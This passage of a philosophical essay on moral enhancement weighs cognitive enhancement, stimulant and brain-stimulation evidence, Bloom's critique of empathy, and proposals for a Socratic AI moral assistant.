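Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that making people more consistent helps unless people systematically give up the true belief. Suppose a man believes that a certain senator should be punished, and also that she shouldn't. One of these beliefs is true and the other is false. If he notices the contradiction and drops one at random, he is equally likely to end up completely right or completely wrong, so on average half of what he believes about her is still true. His beliefs become more accurate on average only if he is more likely to drop the false one. So Schaefer and Savulescu need to assume that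 people usually drop the false belief, which is plausible but stronger than the neutral assumption they make.

People may also use their reasoning to defend what they already think. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. Some read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On gun control, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so Democrats and Republicans who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results.

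If the finding is right, a drug that improved only mathematical ability might help people argue for whatever they already believed. Openness and bias avoidance are meant to prevent this, but they are probably the hardest of the six to improve with a drug.

### Knowing and doing

Persson and Savulescu's (2011) main objection to Harris, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, is that someone can reason perfectly and still do nothing. They argue that cognitive enhancement can't be an effective remedy for weakness of will, because weak-willed people already know what is right. They accept that learning that racism is false does some good, but they suspect that opposition to racism is often superficial and breaks down when resources become scarce, and they mention the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s.

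Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, report that moral judgement and moral action seem to be only weakly related. People can go wrong before they deliberate, by failing to notice that a situation calls for a moral decision, or afterwards, by wanting something else more or by giving up. They also describe the bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help in an emergency the more witnesses there are, presumably because each feels less responsible. This happens even though most of the bystanders could say that somebody ought to help.

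Professional ethicists should be a good test of whether better deliberation improves behavior, since they spend their careers on moral reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked American professors about eating the meat of mammals. About 60% of ethicists called it morally bad, against 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, against 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the rest. So ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating it, but not much less likely to have eaten it at that meal. People who already worried about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists, so we can't tell how much of the difference in opinion came from reasoning.

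Schaefer thinks indirect enhancement can deal with weakness of will. We could strengthen people's ability to act on their considered judgements, whatever those are, or let people choose to change their own feelings without pressure. Huck is a counterexample, but Schaefer thinks cases like his are unusual. A considered judgement is usually based on more considerations than the impulse that competes with it, and people who fail to act on one are more often keeping money they think they should give away than rescuing a friend from slavery.

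This brings him close to Persson and Savulescu, who also want people to act on their own moral judgements. Schaefer says that a programme with only that aim would be indirect and would escape his objections. He still rejects attempts to strengthen altruism and justice in everybody, including people who have considered the matter and think morality demands something else.

### Clever people with bad aims

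A stronger will and better reasoning would also help a terrorist. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that science is making it possible for small groups, or even individuals, to harm millions of people. In a population of billions, a few people will want to. If cognitive enhancement speeds up science, it will make the misuse of weapons of mass destruction more likely, until we find effective moral enhancements.

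Harris replies that science also protects people. He points to vaccines, which can save lives as quickly as a disease can take them. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about the "village idiot", whose incompetence may do enormous damage in a world connected by technology. Making people kinder won't prevent accidents, asteroids or new diseases, but cleverer scientists might. Meanwhile, people die every day whom faster research could have saved.

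Persson and Savulescu answer that it takes less knowledge and cooperation to spread a disease than to stop one. The campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country. They also say they don't want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, because scientists may need it to find moral enhancements in time. They ask why we can't pursue both.

The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose cognitive enhancement sped up medicine enough to save a million lives a year, but each year added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people. The expected loss would be 800,000 lives a year, fewer than the million saved. If the added chance were 2 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 1.6 million, far more than the number saved. Persson and Savulescu also count the loss of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed, so for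 them even a much smaller risk could outweigh the medical benefits. But counting those lives also gives more weight to any catastrophe that cleverer scientists would prevent.

### Do drugs improve reasoning?

These arguments assume that a drug could make people reason better. The best-studied candidates are stimulants, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders and sleepiness. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of people who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly by helping with recall, sustained attention and self-restraint. With an effect of that size, a random person on methylphenidate would outperform a random person on placebo about 56% of the time. Modafinil improved performance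 by 0.12 standard deviations, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect.

These are averages over fairly simple tests, and moral problems are usually more complicated. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people all three drugs and a placebo on different days and asked them to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs they spent more time and made more moves, but their choices became less systematic, and people who did better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. The drugs seem to have made people try harder without improving their thinking. This fits the suggestion, discussed by Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, that smart drugs may work partly by increasing motivation. They also note that researchers still dispute whether the drugs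 work at all.

None of this is evidence about moral reasoning, where the gains would probably be smaller. Suppose reasoning ability and sensitivity to consequences have a correlation of 0.2 and the link is entirely causal. A drug that improved reasoning by 0.21 standard deviations would then raise sensitivity to consequences by only about 0.04 standard deviations, too little for a drug trial of ordinary size to detect.

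### Does brain stimulation?

Researchers have tested whether brain stimulation changes moral judgements. They can pass a weak electric current through the scalp to make part of the brain more or less excitable, or use magnetic pulses to disrupt it briefly. Most have targeted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region Greene linked to utilitarian answers in his early scans. If he was right, exciting it should produce more utilitarian answers and disrupting it should produce fewer.

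Two small experiments found the reverse. Kuehne, Heimrath and colleagues (2015) used a current that should excite the region on the left side of the brain, and people gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. Tassy and colleagues (2012) disrupted the region on the right side, and people gave more. The two sides may do different things, and both results need repeating. Still, the results should worry anyone who hopes to make people more utilitarian by stimulating the brain's reasoning region.

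The most interesting result is that brain stimulation can reduce cheating. Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, asked 145 people to roll a die in private and report the result, knowing that some results earned money. People cheated a good deal after sham stimulation and much less after a current that excited the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The stimulation didn't change their moral beliefs. In a second experiment, with 156 people, it reduced cheating only when the money went to the cheater rather than to someone else.

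Stimulating a brain region that people use for reasoning therefore seems to have helped them act on beliefs they already had, which counts against the assumption that better reasoning and better motivation need separate treatments. An independent team still needs to repeat the experiment, because the effect of a single session of electrical stimulation is uncertain. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled such studies and found no reliable effect on cognition, although other researchers criticised their methods.

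The 2017 paper *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation is unlikely to improve people's morality across the board, and will more likely change their tendencies in some decisions but not others. The experiments on honesty fit this pattern well. Overall, there is some evidence that biomedical methods can slightly improve memory and attention, and some that they can change moral behaviour, but very little that they can improve moral reasoning.

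### Doing both

Pavarini and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat cognitive and moral capacities as separate. Studies have found that people short of sleep cheat more in a trivia quiz, and that people who practised calming their minds were more likely to offer a seat to someone in pain. The influence may also go the other way. In one experiment, people who recalled feeling grateful were almost twice as likely to show self-control afterwards. In another, people who read that they would probably end up alone did worse on tests of logical reasoning.

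Some of this evidence is shaky. Several of the studies gave people a tiring task meant to use up their self-control, such as naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour, and found that they then cheated more or gave less. But when 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people to see whether such tasks use up self-control, they found an effect close to zero (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues 2016). The general claim still holds, because nobody doubts that exhausted people behave worse. But that doesn't mean a drug that made rested people more alert would make them kinder, and Pavarini and colleagues don't claim it would.

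If cognitive and moral capacities do affect each other, it may be impossible to enhance one and postpone enhancing the other. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) makes this objection to Persson and Savulescu. Gordon and Ragonese add that postponing cognitive enhancement would also postpone moral enhancement, because scientists need to be clever to discover it. They propose giving cognitive enhancers first to researchers who work on moral enhancement. Once those researchers have found a safe and effective moral enhancer, anyone else who wants to become cleverer would have to take it before a cognitive one. This rule would be hard to enforce, because the people Persson and Savulescu fear most would be the least likely to obey it, and a pill that made people much cleverer would soon have a black market.

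*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) suggests adding cognitive enhancement and weakening self-interest, so that people's existing moral feelings win more often. This has an advantage for anyone who shares Kudlek's worry. Suppose a woman's wish to keep her money has a strength of 10 and her concern for the poor a strength of 6. If a drug halved the wish, she would give. On the footbridge, where she has nothing to gain, her horror at pushing and her concern for the five would be as strong as before, so she would do more good without becoming any less utilitarian about the trolley. But she might stop looking after herself, and weaker self-interest wouldn't help her choose between her own child and a stranger's.

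### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that empathy, one of the feelings people most want to strengthen, does more harm than good. In *Against Empathy*, he compares it to a spotlight because it makes us care about whoever is in front of us and neglect everyone else. It also favours people who are like us, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people at once. He would rather people relied on compassion and concern, which he thinks they can feel without sharing anyone's pain.

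Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept most of this description but not the conclusion. They point out that compassion and concern have the same faults. We feel more concern for one child we can see than for a thousand we can't, and they think this is because concern comes from empathy. If so, people who got rid of empathy might stop caring about others altogether. Understanding that someone is in pain isn't enough to make us want to help, since con men and torturers also understand their victims' pain.

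They think empathy means imagining what someone else feels, which people can do deliberately. If you hear that you will probably be in severe pain this afternoon, you immediately imagine it and look for a way out. If the pain is a year away, you hardly think about it. But you can reason that it will be just as bad when it comes, then make yourself imagine it and book a dentist appointment. They think people can do the same for strangers. You can ask whether someone's skin colour or dirty clothes make his suffering matter less, conclude that they don't, and make yourself imagine his suffering. For a large group, you can imagine one member's suffering and remind yourself that everyone else's is just as real.

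Persson and Savulescu admit that our concern for a large group would still be weaker than it ought to be. The method also takes some motivation, so it may not help people who don't care at all. Still, it shows how a motivational and a deliberative enhancement could work together. The man who gives to the appeal with the saddest photograph has plenty of empathy, but the photograph determines who receives it. If he learned to ask what the same money would do elsewhere, and then to imagine the people it would help, a drug that strengthened his empathy would do much more good.

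### A Socratic assistant

Francisco Lara wants to improve people's moral deliberation with an AI assistant instead of drugs. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), he objects that a person whose altruism comes from a change to her nervous system is a passive recipient, even if she agreed to it. In therapy or education, she can think about each change as it happens and reject it. His assistant would question its users as Socrates did, without telling them what to do or favoring any moral view, and would use virtual reality to help them see a situation differently. *Rage against the authority machines* (2024), which discusses how to design such advisers, likewise argues that following moral advice doesn't by itself make anyone a better moral agent.

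Existing chatbots can change people's minds. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed 767 Americans an argument from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Their answers moved towards the advice they read, though 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. Participants read one piece of advice and had no dialogue, so the experiment doesn't test Lara's idea, but it shows why he wants the assistant to be neutral.

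Conversation may work better on facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that answered their specific arguments. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This improved what Schaefer and Savulescu call empirical competence, but the AI was trying to persuade people of a particular conclusion, which Lara's assistant would not do. A fair test of his proposal would check whether people who had talked to the assistant could spot contradictions and irrelevant factors in new moral problems weeks later, without its help.
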